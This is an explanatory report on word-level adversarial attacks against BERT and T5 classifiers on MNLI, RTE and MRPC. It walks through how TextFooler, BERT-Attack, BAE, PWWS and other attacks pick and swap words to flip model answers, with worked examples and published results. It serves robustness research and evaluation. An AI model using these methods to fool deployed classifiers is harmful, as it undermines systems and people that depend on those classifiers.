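# How BERT and T5 classifiers hold up under word-level attacks on inference and paraphrase benchmarks

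## BERT, T5 and the three benchmarks

BERT (2018) and T5 (2019) are families of language models from Google. Both are transformers, neural networks that turn each token of a text (a word or part of one) into a vector and update that vector at each layer with information from other tokens. Both learn general knowledge of the language by pretraining on a huge body of mostly unlabelled text, then learn a particular task by fine-tuning on labelled examples. A popular use of the fine-tuned models is judging whether one sentence follows from another, or whether two sentences mean the same thing.

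BERT and T5 classifiers do well on ordinary inference and paraphrase test data, but much less well on inputs altered to fool them. Replacing a few words with near-synonyms often turns a right answer into a wrong one. A word-level attack automates the search for such replacements while trying to keep the correct answer unchanged. Published results differ on whether T5 withstands these attacks better than BERT, and explaining the differences requires attention to what each model learned, from which data, and how researchers measured performance.

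Neither family is new or large by present standards. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, argued that fine-tuning a moderate-sized model still worked better than using a general-purpose one for a single specific task. They also pointed out that NLP researchers kept using the smaller 2018 BERT as a baseline even though better models had become easy to fine-tune.

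### Pretraining

BERT is an encoder-only model, which turns text into vectors and doesn't generate text on its own. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained it on two tasks at once. The main one is masked language modelling, in which the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random and BERT predicts each of them from the text on both sides. The program replaces a picked token with a mask symbol 80% of the time and with a random one 10% of the time (so "my dog is hairy" might become "my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged the other 10%. It doesn't always use the mask symbol because that symbol never appears in fine-tuning, so a model that had only made predictions at masks would face an unfamiliar kind of input there.

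About 1.5% of the tokens in BERT's pretraining text were random substitutes that the model had to correct. This probably did little to prepare it for word-swap attacks, because random words are usually much easier to spot than the near-synonyms an attacker uses.

The other task is next-sentence prediction. BERT receives two stretches of text and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source. Half the pairs are real and half are random. A real pair might be "The man went to the store" and "he bought a gallon of milk", while a random pair might follow the same opening with a remark about penguins. Devlin and colleagues added this task because inference and question answering depend on how two sentences relate, which predicting single words does not directly teach. BERT has therefore been trained on sentence pairs before fine-tuning, though not on judging their meaning.

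Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, also trained their model, T5, to repair damaged text, but had it generate the missing text. T5 is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder works much as BERT does, with every token able to draw on every other, and its decoder then produces text one token at a time, using the encoder's vectors. The pretraining task, span corruption, removes 15% of the tokens, in runs that average three tokens, and replaces each run with a numbered placeholder. For example, it might remove "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week". The decoder then has to write the first placeholder, "for inviting", the second placeholder, "last", and a closing placeholder.

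Whether the missing tokens come in runs during pretraining hardly affects ordinary accuracy. Raffel and colleagues compared span corruption with a version that picks tokens independently, which is closer to BERT's task. The average score on GLUE, a set of nine English language-understanding tasks, was 83.28 with independent tokens and 83.49 with spans. That difference of 0.21 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.235 across ten reruns of the baseline. The experiment involved no attacks, so it doesn't show whether the objective affects robustness.

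The amount of pretraining text differed far more. BERT's pretraining covered roughly 137 billion tokens in about forty passes over a collection of books and English Wikipedia. The final T5 models trained on about a trillion tokens of filtered web pages.

### The labelled examples in T5's pretraining

Raffel and colleagues pretrained their final T5 models, whose weights they released, on a mixture of span corruption and the supervised tasks in their study. Those tasks include MNLI, RTE and MRPC, the three benchmarks in this report. Anyone who fine-tunes an original T5 checkpoint on MNLI therefore starts from a model that has already trained on labelled MNLI pairs. BERT's pretraining used no labelled task data. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models from several families and list T5 as the only family with this kind of multitask pretraining.

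The share of labelled data in T5's pretraining also changes with model size. Raffel and colleagues sampled each data set in proportion to its number of examples, but treated the near-endless unlabelled text as if it had a fixed size: 710,000 examples for the smallest T5 and 133 million for the largest. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs. By these figures, the smallest model drew roughly one MNLI pair for every two stretches of unlabelled text, and the largest about one for every 340. Any comparison of a small T5 with a large one therefore also compares two different pretraining mixtures.

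The labels apparently didn't help on clean data, where the GLUE average was 83.11 with the mixture and 83.28 without it. But both models were fine-tuned on all the GLUE tasks together, so even the one without the mixture had trained on MNLI before it was tested on RTE.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, a harder successor to GLUE, found that the larger BERT reached 71.6% accuracy on RTE when fine-tuned on RTE alone, and 79.0% when fine-tuned on MNLI first and then RTE. Training on labelled MNLI data can evidently add about seven points on RTE, so some of T5's lead over BERT on that task may have nothing to do with span corruption or having a decoder.

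A later release, T5.1.1, avoids the problem. According to *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), it was pretrained only on span corruption. A robustness result for "T5" can refer to either version, so it is worth checking which one was tested.

The table lists the main sizes of BERT and T5 with the GLUE test scores that Devlin et al. and Raffel et al. reported. The MRPC column gives F1, which penalizes both missed paraphrases and pairs wrongly labeled as paraphrases, because Devlin et al. reported no test accuracy for that task.

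| Model | Parameters | MNLI (matched), % | RTE, % | MRPC, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 84.6 | 66.4 | 88.9 |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 86.7 | 70.1 | 89.3 |
| T5-Small | 60 million | 82.4 | 69.9 | 89.7 |
| T5-Base | 220 million | 87.1 | 80.1 | 90.7 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 89.9 | 87.2 | 92.4 |
| T5-3B | 2.8 billion | 91.4 | 91.1 | 92.5 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 92.2 | 92.8 | 92.8 |

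Although both models are labeled "Base", T5-Base has about twice as many parameters as BERT-Base because its encoder and decoder are each about the size of BERT-Base. Raffel and colleagues note that the two models nonetheless require similar amounts of computation.

Four other encoder-only models appear often in the attack literature. RoBERTa keeps BERT's basic design but pretrains on about 2.2 trillion tokens, roughly sixteen times as many as BERT. ALBERT shares parameters between layers, making it far smaller on disk. ELECTRA is trained to distinguish original tokens from machine-generated replacements. DeBERTa represents a token's content and position with separate vectors.

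### How a sentence pair becomes an answer

Raffel and colleagues illustrate MNLI with the premise "I hate pigeons" and the hypothesis "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity". The right answer is entailment, because if the first sentence is true, so is the second.

For BERT, the two sentences go in as one sequence, with a special classification token at the front and a separator token between them. Each token also carries a marker for the sentence it belongs to. After the last layer, the vector *C* of the classification token stands for the whole pair. Fine-tuning adds one output layer, a matrix *W* with one row per label, and the model's probabilities for the labels are

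softmax(*CW*ᵀ).

With three labels and BERT-Base's 768-number vectors, *W* has 2,304 new weights. These weights start untrained, and fine-tuning adjusts them along with all the pretrained ones. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability.

T5 has no such layer. It takes the pair as ordinary text behind a task prefix: "mnli premise: I hate pigeons. hypothesis: My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity." The decoder then writes the word "entailment". The decoder could also write a word that isn't a label, such as "hamburger". Raffel and colleagues would have counted that as a wrong answer, but they never saw it happen. RTE and MRPC work the same way, with their own prefixes and label words. The original T5 checkpoints were already trained on this format before fine-tuning, since the pretraining mixture used it.

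### MNLI, RTE and MRPC

All three data sets belong to GLUE, which Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing collections. MNLI and RTE test inference, and MRPC tests paraphrase.

| Data set | Labels | Training pairs | Test pairs | Always guessing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | entailment, neutral, contradiction | 392,702 | 20,000 | 36.5% matched, 35.6% mismatched |
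| RTE | entailment, not entailment | about 2,500 | about 3,000 | 50.3% |
| MRPC | equivalent, not equivalent | about 3,700 | about 1,700 | about 68% |

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, the largest of the three benchmarks. MNLI's premises come from ten kinds of American English, including telephone calls, fiction, travel guides and government reports. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote one hypothesis that must be true, one that might be true and one that cannot be true. Only five of the ten kinds appear in the training data. The "matched" half of the test set comes from those five, and the "mismatched" half comes from the other five.

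Four more people then labelled every test pair, and the majority label became the official one. For the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", the official label is neutral, but one annotator chose entailment. Across the validated pairs, 88.7% of individual labels matched the official one, and all five annotators agreed on only 58.2% of pairs. Researchers who study attacks check whether people still give an altered pair its old label, but people also disagree about some unaltered pairs.

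RTE merges the data from four annual competitions on textual entailment, with sentences from news and Wikipedia. Some of the competitions used three labels, and GLUE folds neutral and contradiction into "not entailment". In one example the text reports the death from lung cancer of Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve. The hypothesis is "Christopher Reeve had an accident". He did, as it happens, but the text doesn't tell us so, and the label is not entailment. (The test size in the table is GLUE's figure. The SuperGLUE paper lists 300 for what it describes as the same data, which looks like a slip.)

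RTE's small size makes robustness results on it imprecise. GLUE scores test predictions on its own server, so researchers who attack a model locally tend to use the labelled development set, which for RTE has only about 278 pairs. At 70% accuracy, sampling error alone puts a margin of more than five points on either side of a score, so a gap of a few points between two models can easily be due to chance.

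MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, is the oldest of the three benchmarks. In *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, Dolan and Brockett (2005) used hand-written rules and a classifier to find likely paraphrases in clusters of news stories on the same topic. Human judges then labelled 5,801 pairs. They labelled one pair equivalent in which the first sentence quotes Rumsfeld as saying "We acted because we saw the existing evidence in a new light" and the second states that the US acted because the administration saw the evidence that way.

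About two thirds of MRPC pairs are labelled "equivalent", so a classifier that always gives that answer has an accuracy of about 68% and an F1 of about 81. This makes BERT-Base's F1 of 88.9 in the table above less impressive.

### Keeping score under attack

Three numbers recur in the attack literature. Suppose a test has *N* examples, the model gets *C* of them right, and the attack then makes the model get *S* of those *C* wrong.

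- Clean accuracy is *C*/*N*, the share of unaltered examples the model gets right.
- Attack success rate is *S*/*C*, the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns wrong.
- Accuracy under attack, also called robust accuracy, is (*C* − *S*)/*N*, the share of all examples the model still gets right afterwards.

Examples that the model had wrong from the start stay wrong in this accounting, and the attack skips them. The three numbers are then tied together:

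accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

Any two of clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and attack success rate can be used to calculate the third, which helps when a study reports only two. The measures can also rank the same models differently. In an invented example, two classifiers are tested on 1,000 pairs. Model A gets 700 right, and an attack turns 420 of those wrong, so its attack success rate is 60% and its accuracy under attack is 0.70 × 0.40 = 28%. Model B gets 900 right and loses 585 of them, so its attack success rate is 65% and its accuracy under attack is 0.90 × 0.35 = 31.5%. B is more robust by accuracy under attack, but A is more robust by attack success rate. B has the higher accuracy under attack only because its clean accuracy is higher, and the clean scores of BERT and T5 on RTE are far enough apart for the same thing to happen.

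The extreme case is a classifier that always answers "equivalent" on MRPC. It cannot tell paraphrases from other pairs, yet it is perfectly robust because changing the words never changes its answer. Its attack success rate is zero, and its accuracy under attack stays at 68%.

A fourth number, the perturbation rate, is the share of words in an example that the attack replaces. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) reports it alongside accuracy before and after the paper's attack, TextFooler, on 1,000 random test examples per data set. An attack that must replace a fifth of the words to succeed exposes a different weakness from one that needs to replace only a single word, and it has many more chances to change what the sentence means.

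## How a word-level attack works on a sentence pair

TextFooler is a black-box attack, so it uses only the model's answers and confidence scores. Jin and colleagues designed it to find the words a classifier depends on most and swap them for near-synonyms until the answer changes. Most later word-level attacks follow the same steps but use different methods to carry them out.

### TextFooler step by step

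The attack starts from an example that the model gets right. It deletes one word, gets the model's scores for the shortened text, puts the word back and moves on to the next. A word's importance is how far the correct label's score falls without it. If *X* is the input, *Y* the correct label and *p*(*Y* | *X*) the model's score for that label, then

*I*(*w*) = *p*(*Y* | *X*) − *p*(*Y* | *X* without *w*).

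Sometimes the deletion alone changes the answer to another label, *Z*. TextFooler then adds the rise in that label's score:

*I*(*w*) = [*p*(*Y* | *X*) − *p*(*Y* | *X* without *w*)] + [*p*(*Z* | *X* without *w*) − *p*(*Z* | *X*)].

On a two-label task such as RTE or MRPC, any probability one label loses goes to the other, so a word's importance score doubles if deleting it flips the answer.

TextFooler sorts the words by importance and leaves out stop words, which are common words such as "the" and "when". It takes the remaining words in order and does the following for each:

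1. It lists the word's 50 nearest neighbours in a word-embedding space, a table that gives every word a vector. Jin and colleagues used vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together.
2. It removes neighbours that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining neighbour into the sentence and drops those that change the sentence too much. To measure this, it uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model that turns a whole sentence into a vector, and compares the vectors.
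4. It sends the surviving versions to the model. If any of them changes the answer, TextFooler returns the one most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the correct label's score most and goes on to the next word.

TextFooler's search is greedy, meaning it ranks the words only once and never undoes a replacement. A more thorough search might find a combination of replacements that this search missed, so a model's accuracy under TextFooler is an upper limit on its accuracy against a stronger attacker.

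The third step can also allow a large change to build up over several acceptable ones, because the check in Jin and colleagues' pseudocode compares each new version with the previous one and not with the original.

### Two replacements on an invented pair

Suppose a classifier fine-tuned on RTE receives the text "The city council approved the construction of a new bridge in March" and the hypothesis "The council approved a new bridge". It correctly answers "entailment", with a score of 0.91. The attack may change only the hypothesis. Deleting its words one at a time gives these invented scores (leaving out the stop words "the" and "a"):

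| Deleted word | Entailment score | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| approved | 0.42 (answer flips) | 0.98 |
| bridge | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| council | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| new | 0.88 | 0.03 |

TextFooler starts with "approved". Among its neighbours, "approval" fails the part-of-speech filter, while "endorsed", "accepted" and "authorized" pass every check and give entailment scores of 0.64, 0.70 and 0.78. Changing the classifier's answer requires a score below 0.5, so TextFooler keeps the lowest-scoring word, "endorsed", and moves on to "bridge". Replacing "bridge" with "span" lowers the score to 0.41, and replacing it with "viaduct" lowers it to 0.37, so either word changes the answer to "not entailment". TextFooler picks "span" because the sentence encoder puts that version closer to the original, and returns "The council endorsed a new span".

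The search took 12 queries: one for the original, six for the deletions and five for the candidates. It replaced two of the hypothesis's six words, a perturbation rate of 33%. The rate is 11% if the premise's 12 words are also counted.

Most people would probably still call the altered pair an entailment. If the last word were "viaduct", the pair would no longer be an entailment, because a new bridge need not be a viaduct. TextFooler doesn't test for this difference. Its encoder measures how similar two versions of a sentence are, not whether the premise still implies the hypothesis.

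### What the other attacks change

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaces the fixed list of neighbours with suggestions from a pretrained BERT, which depend on the surrounding sentence. It measures a word's importance by masking the word instead of deleting it. To find replacements, however, it leaves the word visible and takes BERT's most likely tokens at that position, because if it masked "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. One pass through BERT produces suggestions for every position.

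BERT-Attack needs more computation to replace rare words. BERT's tokenizer splits these words into pieces, so the attack has to combine the suggestions for each piece and rank the combinations by the probability BERT assigns them. A word split into three pieces, with 50 suggestions for each, has 125,000 combinations.

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) also takes candidates from BERT, but it masks the word first. It filters the top 50 predictions by part of speech and sentence similarity, since "bad" fits into "the food was ___" as easily as "good" does. It can also insert new words next to important ones. BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, but only on sentiment tasks, so its substitutions on an inference task can include antonyms.

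PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, takes its candidates from WordNet, a hand-built database of English synonyms. It comes from Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, and differs mainly in the order of replacement. For each word *i*, it finds the synonym that lowers the correct label's score most and records that fall as Δ*P*ᵢ. It also records the word's saliency *S*ᵢ, the fall when an unknown-word symbol takes the word's place. It then replaces words in descending order of

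softmax(*S*)ᵢ × Δ*P*ᵢ.

Saliency affects this order only mildly. A word with a saliency of 0.5 gets about 1.5 times the weight of one with 0.1 (*e* to the power 0.4). PWWS therefore favours words that have a damaging synonym available, whereas TextFooler starts with the words the model relies on, even if they have no good replacement. The original PWWS also swaps names for others of the same type, such as one place for another. This may do little harm in news topic classification, but it would invalidate many inference pairs.

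*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses both typos and word substitutions. For each important word, it tries adding a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a character with a look-alike, and substituting a neighbouring word ("silly" for "foolish"). It then uses whichever change lowers the score most. Li, Ji and colleagues reasoned that a model with a fixed dictionary gives every misspelled word the same "unknown" vector. BERT and T5 usually break an unfamiliar string into smaller pieces instead, so a typo affects them differently. Because the attack combines both kinds of change, its results don't cleanly measure sensitivity to either spelling or word choice.

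The geometry attack is a white-box attack, which uses the inside of the model. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, assumed a classifier like BERT, with an output layer that picks the label from a single vector *v* for the whole text. The output layer divides the space of possible vectors into regions, one for each label. An algorithm called DeepFool, borrowed from research on images, estimates the nearest point *b* on the boundary of the current region. The attack then takes the most important word and tries each of its WordNet synonyms. If *v*ₘ is the text's vector with synonym *m* in place, it picks the synonym with the largest value of

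(*v*ₘ − *v*) · (*b* − *v*) / ‖*b* − *v*‖,

which is how far the synonym moves the text towards the boundary. If every synonym moves it the other way, the attack leaves the word alone. Unlike TextFooler, it recalculates the importance of the remaining words after each replacement.

### Which sentence may change

An attack on a movie review can change any part of the review, but for a sentence pair the researcher has to decide which sentence the attack can change. The available tools differ on this. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) introduced a commonly used software library, built by splitting 16 published attacks into interchangeable parts. The library's version of TextFooler keeps the premise fixed and changes only the hypothesis. This rule relies on the inputs being named "premise" and "hypothesis", so it doesn't cover MRPC, whose sentences have no such roles. The library's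 version of PWWS doesn't have this rule and can change both sentences.

It matters a lot which of the two sentences the attack changes. Li, Ma and colleagues attacked each sentence separately, and TextFooler left BERT with 9.6% accuracy on matched MNLI when it changed the hypothesis but 25.3% when it changed the premise. For their own attack they preferred the premise because it averages 21 words against the hypothesis's 11, which gives BERT more context to suggest replacement words.

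Changing a word in one sentence can also change how the two sentences relate. Jin and colleagues give the premise "a kid with red hat is running" and the hypothesis "a kid is running". Replacing "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis breaks the entailment, because the kid may be a boy. The same swap in the premise preserves it, because a girl is a kid. In a paraphrase task, such a swap in either sentence can change the correct label, because the two sentences have to mean the same thing.

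Words that both sentences share cause a second problem, because a classifier may treat them as evidence that the sentences agree, regardless of what the sentences mean. In the bridge example, all six words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise before the attack, and only four did afterwards. Swapping words in only one sentence mostly removes matches, so it should push a model that relies on word overlap towards "not entailment" or "not equivalent". Pairs with a positive label should therefore be easier to attack.

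Shi and Huang (2019), in *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification*, found strong signs that BERT relies on word overlap. They took two sentences from different MRPC pairs and put the same new words into both. BERT's accuracy on these non-paraphrases fell from 100% to 2%. When they replaced each shared word in true paraphrases with the same new word in both sentences, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 45.6%, even though the words still matched.

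An attack that can change both sentences usually has no rule for replacing a shared word the same way in each. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an MRPC example in which both sentences describe crews installing a culvert. The attack replaces "culvert" with "drains" in one sentence and "septic" in the other, and "travel" with "voyage" in one and "tours" in the other. If a model then no longer classifies the sentences as equivalent, it is hard to say whether that is an error.

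### Why the same attack is a different test for T5

TextFooler and the other black-box attacks need a score for the correct label. BERT's output layer supplies one directly, but T5 writes a word. Morris and colleagues require a classifier to return an array of scores, so anyone who attacks T5 with their library has to construct that array first. A natural way is to compute how likely the decoder is to write each possible label. For a label *y* made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, this likelihood is

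*L*(*y*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *X*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *X*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*y*ₙ | *X*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

Dividing each label's likelihood by the sum over all the labels gives scores that add up to one, as BERT's do.

Dividing each label's likelihood by the two labels' combined likelihood can change which words the attack targets. Suppose T5 gives "entailment" a likelihood of 0.54 and "not_entailment" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 going to other text. Deleting some word makes the input odd and halves both likelihoods, to 0.27 and 0.18. Measured by raw likelihood, the word's importance is 0.27. With the division, the entailment score is 0.60 before and after the deletion, so the word's importance is zero. Labels of different lengths raise a similar issue, because each extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one. Some researchers may prefer to average over tokens, which favours the longer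 label.

A cruder method is to give the label T5 generates a score of 1 and the others 0. Most deletions then leave the score at 1, so the attack has almost nothing to rank words by. A control run by Jin and colleagues suggests how much this would matter. When they replaced words in random order on SNLI, an older inference data set, BERT kept 59.2% accuracy under attack instead of 4.0%, at the same perturbation rate. That control removed only the ranking. Scores of 0 and 1 also can't be used to identify which of several unsuccessful replacements came closest to changing the label. A T5 model tested this way could therefore look robust only because the attacker had so little information.

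Tokenizers cause smaller differences. BERT and T5 split words differently, so a replacement that is a single token for one model may be three for the other. BERT-Attack's importance test relies on a mask symbol used throughout BERT's pretraining. T5 has no identical symbol, only the numbered placeholders from span corruption, so if the tool inserts BERT's mask symbol anyway, T5 processes it as unfamiliar text. TextFooler avoids this problem because it deletes words instead of masking them.

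If an attack receives T5's whole input as one string, it can also replace the words that the input format adds, such as "hypothesis:". T5's input then contains a damaged instruction as well as an altered sentence. BERT's input has no such words. Yang and colleagues treat the prompt and the sample as separate inputs, and the prompts in their printed examples are intact.

BERT-Attack and BAE are more closely related to BERT targets than to T5 targets, because both use BERT to propose replacement words. Li, Ma and colleagues drew candidates from BERT-Base whatever model they were attacking, so when the target is a fine-tuned BERT-Base, the attacker and the target began as the same network. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that this may make the attack weaker against BERT, since the words BERT proposes may not shift a BERT classifier's internal vectors very much.

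Garg and Ramakrishnan ran TextFooler and the word-replacing form of BAE on seven data sets. BAE did more damage than TextFooler in 13 of 14 comparisons on two older kinds of network, but in only one of seven on BERT. This may be because BAE chooses its replacement words with BERT, the same pretrained model the BERT classifiers are built on. If so, BAE should be a harder test for T5 than for BERT. But BAE's words also fit their context better than TextFooler's, and any model pretrained on ordinary text might cope better with words that fit. Garg and Ramakrishnan did not test T5, and none of their data sets involves sentence pairs.

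The geometry attack needs the most adaptation because T5 has no output layer that divides its vectors into label regions. Yang and colleagues instead used the gradient of the generation loss, which shows how a small change to the input's vectors would make the correct answer less likely. For a word split into several tokens, they averaged the gradients. They scored candidates by the absolute size of the movement along the gradient. Taken literally, this would give a high score to a word that moves the text far in the wrong direction, which Meng and Wattenhofer's formula does not do.

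Yang and colleagues fine-tuned OPT both with and without an output layer, so they could compare the two. On movie reviews, adding the layer raised the attack success rate from 23.0% to 31.5% for the smallest OPT model and from 19.2% to 27.4% for the second smallest. For the four larger models, the difference was under 1.5 points. They explain that a final layer makes it easier for DeepFool to find the best direction. So a small BERT classifier may face a stronger form of this attack than a T5 of similar size.

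Another option is to keep the same attack but generate the adversarial examples on a surrogate model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT and RoBERTa in *Adversarial GLUE*. Every model is then tested on the same altered sentences, but the search chose them because they lowered the performance of BERT or RoBERTa, so they don't target T5's own weaknesses.

### Thresholds and query limits

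Even TextFooler's own settings differ between the paper and the code. Jin and colleagues state a minimum word similarity of 0.7, but according to notes in TextAttack's code, the original program used 0.5. The same notes report that the program omitted a division by π when it compared sentences, so its sentence-similarity threshold of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.84 on the correct scale. TextAttack's version compares sentences in windows of 15 words and skips this check on shorter texts. It would skip an MNLI hypothesis of average length if it counted only the hypothesis, but not if it counted the premise too.

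Thresholds for the other attacks vary as well. BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.8, while TextAttack's version of PWWS has no similarity check. The library's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly, because a higher success rate may come from a better search or from looser rules about which replacements are allowed.

The check may have little effect on short sentences. When Jin and colleagues removed it, BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on movie reviews, but only from 9.6% to 7.9% on matched MNLI. They note that the encoder is less sensitive to changes in sentences of under 20 tokens. Wang, Xu and colleagues also used a simpler rule, discarding any word-level example with more than 15% of its words changed. The bridge example would pass this rule only if the count covered both sentences rather than the hypothesis alone.

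Query limits also matter. TextFooler needed 78 queries on average to attack BERT through the hypothesis of a matched MNLI pair, and BERT-Attack needed 19. A limit that is high enough for those sentences may be too low for RTE, where the first sentence can be much longer. Ranking the words takes one query per word, so an attack on a 60-word pair with a limit of 50 queries would stop before replacing anything.

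Each query takes more compute on a larger model, so researchers may be tempted to reduce the number of candidate replacements the attack tries for each word. TextAttack warns that its version of BERT-Attack is very slow and suggests using fewer candidates. If researchers do this only for the largest T5 models, those models face an easier test than BERT did.

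## Live attacks on BERT and related encoders

A live attack searches for new word replacements against each model it tests, so each model faces its own set of altered sentences. TextFooler brought BERT's accuracy on MNLI below 10% in 2019, and later attacks have brought it close to zero. There is less evidence on paraphrase data, and very little on RTE.

### MNLI

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on BERT-Base and on InferSent and ESIM, two older recurrent networks without BERT's pretraining. Li and colleagues attacked BERT-Base with BERT-Attack, changing the hypothesis in one run and the premise in another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the lowest scores in *RL-ATTACK*, where they used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a particular BERT classifier. Each table cell gives the matched result followed by the mismatched one.

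| Attack | Model | Sentence changed | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy under attack, % | Perturbation rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | InferSent | hypothesis | 70.9 / 69.6 | 6.7 / 6.9 | 13.8 / 14.6 |
| TextFooler | ESIM | hypothesis | 77.6 / 75.8 | 7.7 / 7.3 | 14.5 / 14.6 |
| TextFooler | BERT-Base | hypothesis | 85.1 / 82.1 | 9.6 / 8.3 | 15.2 / 14.6 |
| TextFooler | BERT-Base | premise | 85.1 / 82.1 | 25.3 / 22.9 | 26.5 / 24.7 |
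| BERT-Attack | BERT-Base | hypothesis | 85.1 / 82.1 | 7.9 / 7.0 | 8.8 / 8.0 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT-Base | premise | 85.1 / 82.1 | 11.9 / 13.7 | 7.9 / 7.1 |
| RL-ATTACK | BERT | hypothesis | not reported | 0.9 / 0.8 | 3.2 / 3.0 |

On matched MNLI, TextFooler overturned 91% of InferSent's correct answers, 90% of ESIM's and 89% of BERT's. BERT had slightly higher accuracy under attack than the other two, partly because its clean accuracy was the highest. On SNLI, the older inference data set, BERT's accuracy under attack was 4.0%, below ESIM's 5.1%.

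TextFooler needed to replace fewer than two of the 11 words in an average matched MNLI hypothesis, and BERT-Attack about one. BERT-Attack remained effective even when it did not target the most important words first. In tests by Li and colleagues, it cut BERT's accuracy to 20.2% when it replaced words in random order and to 27.2% when it began with the least important words.

Li and colleagues also attacked BERT-Large, whose accuracy fell from 86.4% to 13.2%. They don't state which sentence they changed, but their general preference for premises and the perturbation rate of 7.4% both suggest that it was the premise. If so, the result should be compared with BERT-Base's 11.9% rather than its 7.9%. The gap is then 1.3 points, which is small enough to be sampling error on 1,000 pairs, so it isn't good evidence that the larger model is more robust.

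An untrained version of RL-ATTACK left BERT with 3.0% and 2.1%, so most of RL-ATTACK's improvement over BERT-Attack didn't come from reinforcement learning. Looser rules probably explain much of it. The attacker can replace any token with any other, including punctuation, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they set no constraint on grammar. In their example, the attacker changes the full stop after "people" to a "g", and BERT's answer changes from entailment to neutral. TextFooler's rules would not allow this change, which is a typo rather than a synonym.

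RL-ATTACK's perturbation rate of about 3% is also less impressive than it looks. Three percent of an 11-word hypothesis is a third of a word, so the rate must include the premise as well. Changing one token in a pair of about 32 words gives roughly the reported rate. By that count, RL-ATTACK changes about as many words as BERT-Attack, and the difference between 3.2% and 8.8% comes mostly from dividing by different word counts.

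Chen and colleagues list four other attacks that use only the predicted label, not the scores. With 1,000 queries per example, each reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.9% on matched MNLI and 1.7% on mismatched. Hiding the scores therefore protects BERT very little if the attacker can make enough queries. An attack designed for labels alone would also be a fairer test of T5 than TextFooler with scores of 0 and 1.

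### MRPC

The main MRPC results come from attacks with different aims. In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, Yin, Long and colleagues (2020) tested how robust encoders are to the mistakes English learners make. They took eight kinds of error, including wrong prepositions, wrong verb forms and poor word choices, from a collection of corrected student essays. For each kind, they listed which tokens could replace one another. For word choice, the list was ten WordNet synonyms of the original word.

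One version of the test inserted errors at random, choosing each kind of error in proportion to how common it is in the essays. The other searched for errors that would change the model's answer. Both could alter at most 15% of the tokens, and only in the first sentence of an MRPC pair or the hypothesis of an MNLI pair. A greedy search worked much like TextFooler's. A genetic search kept a population of altered sentences, combined the most damaging ones and added more random errors. Yin and colleagues did not run the genetic search on MNLI because it would have taken too long.

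The table gives attack success rates for BERT-Base, RoBERTa-Base, InferSent and ELMo, an older pretrained encoder built on a recurrent network.

| Model | MRPC clean accuracy, % | MRPC, random errors | MRPC, greedy search | MRPC, genetic search | MNLI matched, greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 75.4 | 6.5% | 53.4% | 79.2% | 36.5% |
| ELMo | 80.3 | 10.0% | 60.8% | 81.1% | 29.6% |
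| BERT | 86.5 | 3.7% | 31.3% | 59.0% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 89.9 | 3.0% | 20.5% | 38.9% | 20.7% |

RoBERTa held up best on both data sets. The models got different examples right before the attack, which could distort the comparison, so Yin and colleagues also compared them on just the MRPC pairs that every model had answered correctly. The greedy search succeeded on 14.4% of these pairs for RoBERTa, 22.1% for BERT and 46.8% for ELMo. The order stayed the same, but the gap between BERT and RoBERTa narrowed.

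Choosing errors by search did far more damage than introducing them at random. Random errors altered 14.5% of the words in an MRPC sentence and overturned 3.7% of BERT's correct answers. The genetic search altered only 8.8% of the words and overturned 59.0% of the correct answers. It also succeeded almost twice as often as the greedy search, which altered 8.0% of the words. Other greedy attacks, such as TextFooler and BERT-Attack, may also miss many successful combinations of word changes.

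The study overlaps with synonym attacks more than its title suggests. Successful greedy attacks on BERT's MRPC answers made 198 changes, of which 93 were to word choice and 57, the next largest group, were to subject-verb agreement. No successful attack relied on word order.

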